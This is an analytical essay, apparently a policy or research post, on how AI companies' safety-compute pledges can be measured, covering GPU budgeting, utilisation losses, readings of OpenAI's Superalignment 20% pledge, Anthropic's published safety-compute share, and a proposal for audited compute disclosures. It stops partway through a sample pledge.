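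The form of the budget matters too, because research tends to need chips in bursts. Suppose a team has 100 chips for a quarter, or 219,000 GPU-hours. An experiment that needs 400 chips for a week uses 67,200 GPU-hours, less than a third of the budget, but the team can't run it without borrowing 300 chips. If OpenAI's flex requests were often for experiments like this, refusing them would have stopped work that the team had enough GPU-hours to run.

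### Occupied chips and working chips

Occupancy is the share of available GPU-hours during which a job holds the GPU. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), which monitored 319 GPUs at a university, reports that many clusters give each GPU to a single job for its whole reservation. The GPU then counts as occupied even if the job isn't using it, for example because a researcher has gone home and left a session open.

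*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) calls this state "execution-idle" and measures it over 31 days on 756 GPUs in an academic cluster, which may be quite unlike an AI company's.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The usual measure in AI training is model FLOPs utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires and leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. Engineers also use the term "GPU utilisation" for the share of time that a chip is running anything at all. A chip can score 100% on that measure while working at a third of its peak speed.

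Published figures for large clusters are therefore hard to compare. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an older analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found a median GPU utilisation of about 52%, which presumably means time spent running. In spring 2026 The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a model FLOPs utilisation of about 11% on some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a competitor called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's rivals struggled to exceed 40%.

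The 11% is also hard to interpret, because it might be an average over running jobs or over all the chips xAI had. If it covers all the chips, xAI could have been running jobs at a respectable 40% on just over a quarter of them, with the rest idle. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to research happening in bursts, since chips have less to do while researchers study their results.

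Safety researchers may have lower utilisation than their colleagues, since many of their experiments are small. *SAKURAONE* (2026) analyses a cluster that one organisation uses to develop language models. Large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small jobs spent most of their time below 20% utilisation. Suppose a safety group holds 20% of a company's GPU-hours on identical chips and reaches 15% of peak speed, while everyone else reaches 40%. The group performs only 8.6% of the company's operations, even though it received its full allocation of GPU-hours.

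Low utilisation isn't always wasteful. A researcher could spend a week making a small experiment run twice as fast, but if the experiment only takes an afternoon, it's usually better to run it as it is.

### A thousand chips for a year

Suppose a company reserves 1,000 H100s for a safety group for a year. The losses below are invented but not extreme. Each percentage applies to what remains after the previous row.

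| Step | GPU-hours left (millions) | Share of the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips reserved for 8,760 hours | 8.76 | 100% |
| The chips start work a month late | 8.03 | 92% |
| 5% are broken or kept as spares | 7.63 | 87% |
| No job holds the chip 15% of the time | 6.48 | 74% |
| Jobs hold the chip but leave it idle 20% of the time | 5.19 | 59% |
| 5% of the work is lost in crashes and repeated | 4.93 | 56% |
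| The rest runs at 35% of peak speed | 1.72 | 20% |

The last row is in hours of work at full speed. At an H100's 16-bit peak, the whole reservation could supply 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, of which the group gets about 6 × 10²⁴ useful ones. The company can truthfully say that it reserved 1,000 chips, but its job records show that an average of 740 were occupied over the year, and the useful arithmetic equals that of 197 chips running at full speed.

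If useful operations used only 11% of the peak speed of all working chips, as at xAI on the broader reading of its figure, the group would get less than 10% of the reservation's maximum instead of 20%.

No company uses close to 100% of the compute it allocates, so an 80% loss doesn't mean that the company has cheated its safety researchers. Losses change safety's share of the total only if the loss rates differ between groups. In the example, jobs occupy the safety group's working chips 85% of the time. If the figure for everyone else is 95% and the group has a fifth of the working chips, its share of the occupied hours is 18.3%, still close to a fifth. Budgeting 2% for safety instead of 20% would reduce its share far more than poor scheduling does.

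Crashes matter most in very large runs. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted hundreds of times, mostly by hardware faults. Small safety experiments mostly avoid this problem because a run on eight chips has far fewer parts that can fail.

### Using less than the share, or more

The simplest reason for a group to use less than its allocation is that it has too few people. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. A fifth of OpenAI's 0.2 GW would have been about 27,500 H100s, or 1,100 per member. Somebody who studies small models by hand would struggle to use that many.

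But the compute wasn't only for that team. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the team might develop a method, and that another team that was good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute. He gave the example of automated interpretability. If researchers had a method that explained parts of a model automatically, they could run it over the company's entire largest model. So unused chips in the team's own budget wouldn't prove that OpenAI had failed to use the promised compute, but the plan also depends on engineering support from other teams.

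Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and compute are each only as useful as the other allows. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

*labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

Under a formula for research that makes AI more capable, doubling a group's compute while its labour stays the same raises its progress by 37%, and ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the progress. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for safety research. If a similar one does, a company that promises a safety group a lot of compute but doesn't let it hire will get disappointing results, and managers will be able to cite the unused chips as a reason to cut the budget.

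Labour in this formula includes AI systems. By late 2026, these systems had made a shortage of programmers a weaker excuse for leaving chips idle. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was limited only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. In 2023, OpenAI's team still had to write most of its own code and had no method ready to run at scale.

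A group can also use more than its allocation. Chips sit idle when customers send fewer requests at night, when a training run finishes early, or when spares aren't needed as replacements. Low-priority jobs can use these chips as long as they stop when somebody needs them back. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, safety research gets 4% of the fleet and 7% sits idle. If safety jobs could run on a third of the idle chips, their share would rise to 6.3% without taking chips from another group.

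Spare capacity suits some experiments much better than others. Testing a model's answers to 10,000 questions splits easily into short jobs, so an interruption loses little work. Training a large model to see whether a safety method still works requires many connected chips for weeks. Researchers who rely on spare capacity will tend to choose the first kind of project, regardless of which is more important. They also have no guarantee that the chips will still be available after the next product launch.

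### Allocation or use as the test of a pledge

The case for judging a pledge by the compute allocated is that the company controls the allocation. An executive can set aside a fifth of the chips but can't make researchers think of good experiments, and it would be unfair to call the promise broken because a project took longer to design than the researchers had hoped. Allocation also reflects the company's priorities.

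Usage targets are also easy to game. Some teams at xAI reportedly reran finished tests to raise their usage figures, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. A safety group required to use 20% of its company's compute could do the same without learning anything.

The argument for measuring use is that idle chips produce no research. A company could allocate a fifth of its fleet to safety at the lowest priority, interrupt the jobs whenever customer demand rose, and still report 20%. It could also refuse to hire the engineers needed to make the allocation useful. Counting the GPU-hours that safety jobs occupied would reveal the shortfall in either case, but not its cause. Brockman's remark to Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" sounds like a statement about use, but he gave no figure.

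I think allocation is the fairer test of whether a company has kept its word, as long as the safety group can get its chips when it asks for them, on the same terms as other research groups. Occupied hours better measure what the research received. Useful operations are a poor measure for either purpose because they penalise small experiments.

When a group is allocated 20% of compute and uses 8%, the job queue usually explains the difference. If the group's jobs waited for days while other teams' jobs ran, the company didn't really provide the 20%. If the queue was empty, the researchers weren't ready to use it, and whether the unused 12% carries over depends on what the company promised. Unused hours expire if the promise was a standing share of the chips. If it was a fixed quantity over four years, they should remain available to the researchers, because otherwise the company could fulfill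 most of its promise in the first year by offering chips before anyone had a use for them.

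## OpenAI's Superalignment pledge tested against each reading

People who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team say the promised compute never came, so there were no unused GPU-hours to argue over. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because that depends on the schedule the company had in mind and on who was supposed to receive the compute, which OpenAI has described differently at different times.

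### From the announcement to the team's dissolution

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and its 20% compute pledge together on 5 July 2023. Leike said in a post reported by AIwire that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so alignment researchers probably already had some of the compute that the new team later used.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work and, according to Kahn's sources, had no further role in directing the team. In December the team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

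Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the fight over Altman. Another said it began at the start. If that source is right, Sutskever's fall from favour can't fully explain it.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work. On 17 May Leike, who had run the project, wrote on X that the team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no figure and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge.

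Kahn's report for Fortune, four days later, did make that accusation. Its half-dozen sources all measured the shortfall against a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, as the announcement specified, rather than a fifth of a growing fleet.

The sources were anonymous. Some feared for their jobs and others for their shares in the company, since OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. (Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was changing the paperwork.) Because of the anonymity, readers can't tell which sources had seen company-wide figures and which knew only what their own team had. Calculating a precise percentage would require the company-wide figures, but someone with a rough idea of OpenAI's total compute could easily notice that a team was getting a tenth of what it had expected.

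In a public reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and outlined their approach to safety. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was then developing much more than theoretical work on making future models safe. The Superalignment team had worked on future models.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

Five members of the US Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions on 22 July 2024. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they wanted the actual percentage.

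OpenAI could answer yes to the senators' question without giving a number. The senators also left out the words "secured to date", so they were asking about a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

OpenAI answered yes in a letter of 31 July signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported that the company would keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. The letter's wording was more careful. It described a commitment from the previous July, spread over several years, to give AI safety no less than a fifth of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". OpenAI added that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

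Altman repeated the point on X on 1 August, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates* (2024). He promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, omitting the word "secured" and the time period. Taken literally, this is a much bigger commitment than the one in the letter.

Some readers objected at once. X lets users write corrections to other people's posts, and Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves one written for Altman's post. The user who wrote it argued that OpenAI had promised the compute specifically to the team led by Sutskever and Leike, and that the team never received it.

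### The figure of 1 to 2%

Neither Fortune nor OpenAI said how much compute the team received. The first published figure came in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

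The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, then the chief technology officer. According to the New Yorker, Murati told him to stop pressing the issue because the commitment had never been realistic.

The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Fortune's half a dozen, since only a limited number of people on a team of about 25 would know about its compute and be willing to discuss it. The two reports therefore shouldn't be counted as ten independent sources, but they agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name.

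According to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026), Sutskever testified in May 2026 that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". His testimony does not clarify the figure. It came in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's turn from a nonprofit into a business. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports.

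The 1 to 2% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the pledge, because "the company's compute" could mean any of several totals. OpenAI's fleet ran on about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and would have reached about 0.3 GW by May 2024 if it grew steadily.

| If "the company's compute" was | 1% to 2% of it is |
|---|---|
| The fleet at the end of 2023 (0.2 GW) | 2 to 4 MW |
| Research compute in May 2024 (three-quarters of 0.3 GW) | 2 to 5 MW |
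| The whole fleet in May 2024 (0.3 GW) | 3 to 6 MW |
| Everything running or on order in July 2023 (0.6 GW, a guess) | 6 to 12 MW |

All the figures in the table are well below a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. Even if we leave out orders and assume that only 120 MW was running that month, a fifth is 24 MW, twice the highest figure.

If the figure is a share of chips, the team's older hardware makes its share of computing capacity smaller. In a fleet where everyone else had H100s, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them A100s, would have 0.6% of the capacity. OpenAI's fleet was more mixed than that in 2023 and 2024, so the reduction was probably smaller.

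The pledge may not have raised the compute devoted to alignment. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the 20% was far more than three times OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment. If so, that earlier investment was well under 7% of the baseline and could easily have been 1% or 2%.

The New Yorker also valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, which hints at how people understood the promise. A fifth of 0.2 GW could run 27,500 H100s. Renting them at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for one year, or $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion for four. The billion-dollar figure therefore fits a fifth of the chips for four years better than a fifth of one year's computing, unless the baseline included large orders.

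### Who was supposed to receive the compute

The argument over who should receive the compute involves two separate changes to the promise. One widens the recipient from the Superalignment team to any team at OpenAI, and the other widens the purpose from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general.

| Date | Speaker | 20% of what | Period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI, opening of the announcement | Compute secured to date | Not stated | "This effort", just after introducing the team |
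| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI, later in the announcement | Compute secured to date | Four years | Solving superintelligence alignment |
| July 2023 | Leike, to 80,000 Hours | Everything available or on order | Not stated | The problem, not necessarily the team |
| 22 July 2024 | The senators | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| 31 July 2024 | OpenAI's letter | Resources it had secured | "Multi-year" | AI safety, across the company |
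| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts, across the company |

OpenAI has good evidence that the compute was never meant for only one team, since it expected many teams to contribute from the start. Leike distinguished the team from the wider effort a year before anyone was arguing about it. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike started to say that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort" and then rephrased it as the effort of aligning superintelligence. He said the same more directly to 80,000 Hours.

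When OpenAI's letter came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, publicly called its account of the pledge "straightforward gaslighting" and wrote that everyone, including people at OpenAI, had taken the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He later corrected this after rereading the announcement, and agreed that OpenAI had committed the compute to superintelligence alignment and not to the team.

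The correction doesn't vindicate the letter, because Stein-Perlman counted only some safety work toward the commitment. He excluded work by the team that handles post-training, and near-term work by OpenAI's safety systems and preparedness teams. He also held that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by giving the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when to provide it, even if the literal wording required nothing until 2027.

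The evidence from 2023 supports him on what work counts. OpenAI had set the Superalignment project apart from its existing safety work. When Wiblin asked what would happen to that existing work, Leike said that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules) and monitoring for abuse had to continue, and that this was done as part of the ChatGPT product. Superalignment was for problems that AI systems didn't have yet.

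OpenAI told the senators that it had "always" meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company. It was right that several teams could use the compute, but it replaced the difficult research problem it had named in 2023 with a category that includes much of the routine work of running a chatbot.

### A verdict for each reading

The table below tests the reports against each combination of baseline, window and recipient. Amounts are in megawatt-years, where one megawatt-year is the computing that one megawatt of chips supplies in a year. They assume a July 2023 baseline of 0.2 GW and a fleet that triples every year. If the baseline included orders, the fixed amounts could be three times as large, although OpenAI couldn't have delivered all of that in the first year. The team ended about ten months after the announcement. If it had 1% to 2% of the fleet throughout, it received 2 to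 3 megawatt-years.

| Baseline and window | Recipient | Due by mid-May 2024 | Due by July 2027 | Verdict if the reports are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the growing fleet, throughout | The team | 34 | 1,600 | Breach |
| A fifth of July 2023 compute, throughout | The team | 34 | 160 | Breach |
| July 2023 compute, 5% a year | The team | 9 | 40 | Probably behind by May 2024; breach once the team closed |
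| July 2023 compute, mostly in year four | The team | 2 to 3 | 40 | On schedule until the team closed, then breach |
| A fifth of July 2023 compute, throughout | Superintelligence alignment, any team | 34 | 160 | Probable breach |
| July 2023 compute, 5% a year | Superintelligence alignment, any team | 9 | 40 | Cannot decide |
| July 2023 compute, mostly in year four | Superintelligence alignment, any team | 2 to 3 | 40 | Consistent with compliance so far |
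| A fifth of July 2023 compute, over several years | All AI safety work | No fixed amount | 40 or 160 | Consistent with compliance |
| A fifth of the growing fleet, throughout | All AI safety work | 34 | 1,600 | Cannot decide |

If OpenAI promised the compute to the team itself, it broke the promise under any schedule. The team closed in May 2024 after ten months, so OpenAI could only have kept the promise by delivering the full four-year amount before then. Everyone who has spoken about the team's compute says it received far less. OpenAI could argue that the groups that took in the team's members inherited its claim to the compute, but that would mean the promise was to the work rather than the team.

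The time window matters more if the pledged compute was for the problem rather than for the Superalignment team. If OpenAI owed a fifth of its July 2023 compute from the beginning, then 34 of the about 170 megawatt-years its fleet supplied over those ten months were due. The Superalignment team used at most about 3. To keep the pledge, other teams would have had to spend the remaining 31, or 18% of the fleet's capacity, on aligning superintelligence. That is very hard to believe. Leike had said in the summer of 2023 that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and Stein-Perlman wrote that other safety work's need for compute was not the reason the team missed out.

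The reports concern one team, though, so they don't strictly prove how much compute the rest of the company put into the problem.

A schedule of 5% a year is harder to judge. It required about 9 megawatt-years by mid-May 2024, at least three times what the team seems to have received. But if the baseline was the 0.12 GW that may have been running in July 2023, the requirement falls to about 5 megawatt-years. A team that had 2% of the May 2024 fleet from the start would have just met that lower requirement. A small contribution from other teams could also make up the shortfall, and if OpenAI counted by the year, it wouldn't have had to provide the first year's full 5% until July 2024.

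The back-loaded schedule, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, fits the New Yorker's figure almost exactly. The magazine's sources presumably meant a share of the current fleet, which was larger than the baseline, so the amount may have been slightly ahead of that schedule. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI adopted the schedule. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic suggests that it didn't, because a company planning to deliver most of the compute in 2026 and 2027 would probably have mentioned the plan.

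If all AI safety work counts, OpenAI may be able to keep the promise without doing any more research on superintelligence, for example by counting the compute used by the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, as well as every use of Astra.

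If the monitored work takes up 10% of OpenAI's fleet, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, the 20% overhead comes to 38 MW. Running the monitoring from September 2026 to the start of July 2027 would take 32 megawatt-years, or four-fifths of the smallest amount due by the deadline. The fleet has presumably grown since 2025, so the real figure could be higher. The monitoring may be worthwhile, but in 2023 Leike described monitoring for abuse as work that the new project would leave to others.

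Altman's post, read literally, implies a much larger commitment. A fifth of the growing fleet for all safety work would be 1,600 megawatt-years by July 2027, which is 40 times the smallest amount and far more than a monitoring system would use. It seems unlikely that Altman meant to promise this. The post was informal and began with a reference to the original pledge, so he probably left out some of the pledge's wording for brevity.

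### Whether the wording misled people

OpenAI could meet the literal terms of its pledge and still have misled people about it. The charge is that it let its employees, recruits and the public believe it would provide a large amount of compute early on, while leaving itself free to provide a small amount later.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its original announcement stated the limits, giving the date of the baseline, the four-year period and the other teams. Attentive readers such as Mowshowitz noticed the fixed baseline within days, and Leike discussed the limits on a podcast two weeks after the announcement, which OpenAI is unlikely to have allowed if it wanted to hide them. The pledge was also voluntary, as Leike pointed out, and the four years aren't over.

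There is also a respectable case for abandoning the pledge, since the research wasn't ready for so much compute, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did so. It told the senators that it was still upholding the pledge. Altman has defended his shifting commitments only in general terms, telling the New Yorker, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that some people want a leader who never changes his mind but that AI changes extremely quickly.

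The evidence that people were misled is stronger than the evidence of a literal breach. OpenAI announced the 20% and the new team in the same sentence, and ended the announcement by asking researchers to apply for jobs. Leike later told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". People who joined or stayed because of the compute had already decided when they learned how little of it they would get, and compute delivered in 2027 would not help anyone who left in 2024. Mowshowitz is angriest about this, because people acted on an offer OpenAI had volunteered and then heard that it was never realistic.

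If Kahn's source is right, the team's own members were never told which schedule applied. They also could not tell from the announcement how much compute they should have in any given month, although their research depended on it.

Journalists still describe the pledge as larger than OpenAI's text supports. The New Yorker wrote that the team itself would get the 20%. Tech Brew, summarising that investigation, described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, with no baseline date. OpenAI isn't responsible for every loose paraphrase, but when the senators asked about 20% of "its computing resources", it could easily have explained that the commitment was a fixed amount, that its share of the fleet was falling quickly, and that most of it might not arrive until 2027. OpenAI answered yes and used the words "had secured", whose importance is clear only to readers who already know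 about the baseline problem. Altman omitted those words the next day.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing how much compute it has used for aligning superintelligence since July 2023. It keeps at least some of the necessary records, since in September 2026 it released a chart of how its chip allocation changed after the Astra tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. If OpenAI also labelled its jobs by purpose, it should be able to say roughly what share of its compute went to this work over the three years.

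## Measuring safety compute from job records, and auditing the result

Anthropic published a share of this kind in September 2026, apparently the first from any leading AI company. IT之家 reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research.

Anthropic called its 6% figure conservative because it counted work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work and left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. If the mixed-purpose work took another 10% of R&D compute, for example, a count by purpose could give as much as 16%.

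If R&D took 68% of Anthropic's compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the 6% of R&D compute that went to safety research was about 4% of the whole fleet. That is about 49,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had added chips by July. A fifth of OpenAI's 0.2 GW in 2023 would have been at most about 27,500 H100s. So Anthropic's 6% was probably more compute than OpenAI's 20%, even under a stricter definition of safety research.

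Anthropic calls its numbers a snapshot and expects them to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. A single week of data can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and that week may not be typical. Suppose safety research uses 4% of R&D compute in most weeks, but a large experiment raises the share to 12% every fourth week. The average would be 6%, a figure that no single week would show. Anthropic also cautioned that the share measures compute use rather than effort.

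Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). The company describes the metrics as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

### A percentage that lost its denominator

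Anthropic published a second compute figure, about 12%, and reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 took it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, the part of R&D that AI systems largely carry out themselves. 9bow (2026) read it the same way in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-led research makes up 12% of all R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety compute.

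Both versions are arithmetically possible. Anthropic separately estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August. If AI-led research also used 26% of R&D compute, and 12% of that was for safety, it would account for 3.1 of the 6 percentage points. The other 2.9 points would be 3.9% of the compute used by the rest of R&D, so the safety share would be about three times as large in AI-led research as in other research. In EconoTimes' version, Claude led 26% of the work but used only 12% of the compute. That is plausible too, because people might keep control of the largest training runs.

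Two reports against one is weak evidence, because both could have misread the same sentence. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would want to know how much those agents use now. This makes the EconoTimes version slightly more convincing but doesn't settle the matter, and the press reports alone don't justify quoting the 12% as a safety share.

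The confusion arose because people can easily quote "about 12%" without saying what it is 12% of. Anthropic could have prevented it with a small table splitting R&D compute into four shares that add up to 100%: AI-led safety research, other AI-led research, other safety research and everything else.

### From job logs to a published share

Larsen and Dean propose verified compute allocation disclosures, a routine way to produce and audit such figures. They want competitors and the public to be able to trust a company that says it is slowing down. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

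The company first logs every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| R&D | Owner, code and datasets; the agent that started the job; the jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | Account, model, amount of text processed, whether the text feeds into training |
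| Internal inference | Account, model, amount of text processed, any R&D jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text processed, the jobs monitored |

For the last three kinds, the company also keeps the text itself, unless a customer's contract forbids storing it.

Next, the company converts all GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent-hours. Larsen and Dean's illustration includes a training job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53, that job counts as about 243,000 H100-equivalent-hours.

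The choice of ratio can change the safety share. Suppose safety jobs use 10,000 hours on H100s and all other jobs use 60,000 hours on GB200s. Safety's share is 6.2% if a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, but 7.7% if it counts as two. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies publish their ratios.

AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Like Anthropic, Larsen and Dean count mixed-purpose work as capabilities. Even a good classifier can badly distort the measured size of a small category. Suppose a company really spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on safety research, and its classifier mislabels 3% of each as the other. The errors add 1.9 percentage points of capabilities work to the safety share and remove only 0.1 points of safety work from it, so the company reports 5.8% instead of 4%.

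According to 9bow, outsiders would need Anthropic's category definitions and a rerun of its classifier on a random sample of the data to check its measurement. The rerun would show whether the company had reported the classifier's output faithfully, but it would repeat the classifier's mistakes, so people also need to classify some of the sample by hand.

Once the company has also estimated its idle compute, it can divide its whole fleet into categories and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

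It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which the company draws at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction *q* of the compute in that category is mislabelled, the chance that at least one of the 30 draws hits it is

*1 − (1 − q)³⁰*

A project that makes up a tenth of the category has a 96% chance of appearing in a given disclosure. For a project that makes up 2%, the chance is 45%, but it rises to 97% over six disclosures, or about three months. Someone still has to recognise from the description that the project is misclassified.

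Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves.

Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. To check for hidden compute, the auditor needs a chip inventory as well as a job log.

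### An audit error as large as the safety share

Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, but in their summary of the estimate, they don't say what total the 6% applies to. If a company reports 4% of its fleet as safety research, an error of 6% of the whole fleet would be larger than the reported share, while an error of 6% of the reported share would be only about a quarter of a percentage point.

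| If the 6% is a share of | Possible error, in percentage points of the fleet | True safety share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | 6 | 0% to 10% |
| R&D compute | 4.1 | 0% to 8.1% |
| Capabilities R&D | 3.8 | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| The reported safety share | 0.24 | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The first row seems most likely, because the proposal is meant to catch capabilities work that a company hides or mislabels anywhere in its fleet. An error of six points is tolerable for that purpose, since an auditor could still easily tell a company that had cut capabilities research to 20% of its compute from one still at 64%. But the same error is larger than the entire reported share for safety research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D and probably comes to about 4% of the fleet, which is also smaller than the error.

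An error's effect on the safety share also depends on its cause. If the company is hiding capabilities work on extra chips equal to 6% of its known fleet, the true safety share is 4 out of 106, or 3.8%, close to the published 4%. If it has mislabelled capabilities work as safety research, the true share could be as low as zero.

An auditor checking a safety pledge should therefore spend most of the effort on jobs labelled as safety research. A sample of 30 of these jobs gives only a rough answer. If three are mislabelled, the best estimate of the category's error rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. The true safety share would then be between 2.9% and 3.9% of the fleet. That range is already much better than one that includes zero, and a larger sample would narrow it.

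### Secrecy, cost and the company's own records

Companies will object that these disclosures reveal their plans, since a fortnightly figure could show competitors when a company started a large training run. Publishing quarterly averages instead would hide most of this, and the auditor would still see the detail. Lifland would ideally have public disclosures but considers them less necessary than verification.

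METR's work at Anthropic offers a model for how auditors can handle confidential information. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but it publicly disagreed with the company in finding it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

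The cost is harder to judge without a trial. Companies already need records of who is using their chips, and Anthropic has sorted a week of its compute use. Human checks and auditors would cost more than the logging. Still, You estimates that Anthropic is spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A tenth of a percent of that would be nearly $40 million, enough for a large team. The same procedure would burden a small company much more, which is a good reason to start with the largest developers.

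Any target for safety compute also gives companies a reason to relabel their work instead of changing it. Larsen and Dean would require companies to state explicitly that they aren't labeling capabilities work as something else, or doing it on compute that the disclosure doesn't cover. An explicit false statement is easier to punish than a generous label. But Larsen and Dean concede that employees could conspire without the leadership knowing.

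The most serious objection is that the auditor depends on logs that the company keeps. Comparing the logs with an independent count of the chips would help. A fleet of 1.2 million H100-equivalents supplies about 403 million H100-equivalent-hours in two weeks. If the logged jobs add up to 350 million and the company reports 28 million idle hours, 25 million hours are unaccounted for, or about 6% of the fleet's capacity. Suppliers' invoices, cloud contracts and electricity meters can help establish how many chips there are and whether they were running.

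An auditor can't use this comparison to detect work the company ran on somebody else's chips, or to check whether a job labelled as safety research deserved the label. Both checks require access to code, contracts and staff. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators who would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which would put them in a much better position than auditors who have only the logs.

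### A pledge that outsiders could check

A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its promise could write something like this:

1. In every calendar quarter of 2027 and 2028, we will provide at least 10% of our R&D compute for safety research. The amount grows or shrinks with our R&D compute in that quarter.
2. R&D compute means all the time that research and development jobs occupy chips we control, whether we own or rent them. It includes experiments, failed runs, final training runs and internal inference. It excludes serving customers, running safeguard classifiers, routine monitoring and idle chips, except as stated in point 6.
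3. We measure compute in H100-equivalent-hours, rating each chip by its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. We are publishing the ratings with this pledge and will not change them, though we will add new chips.
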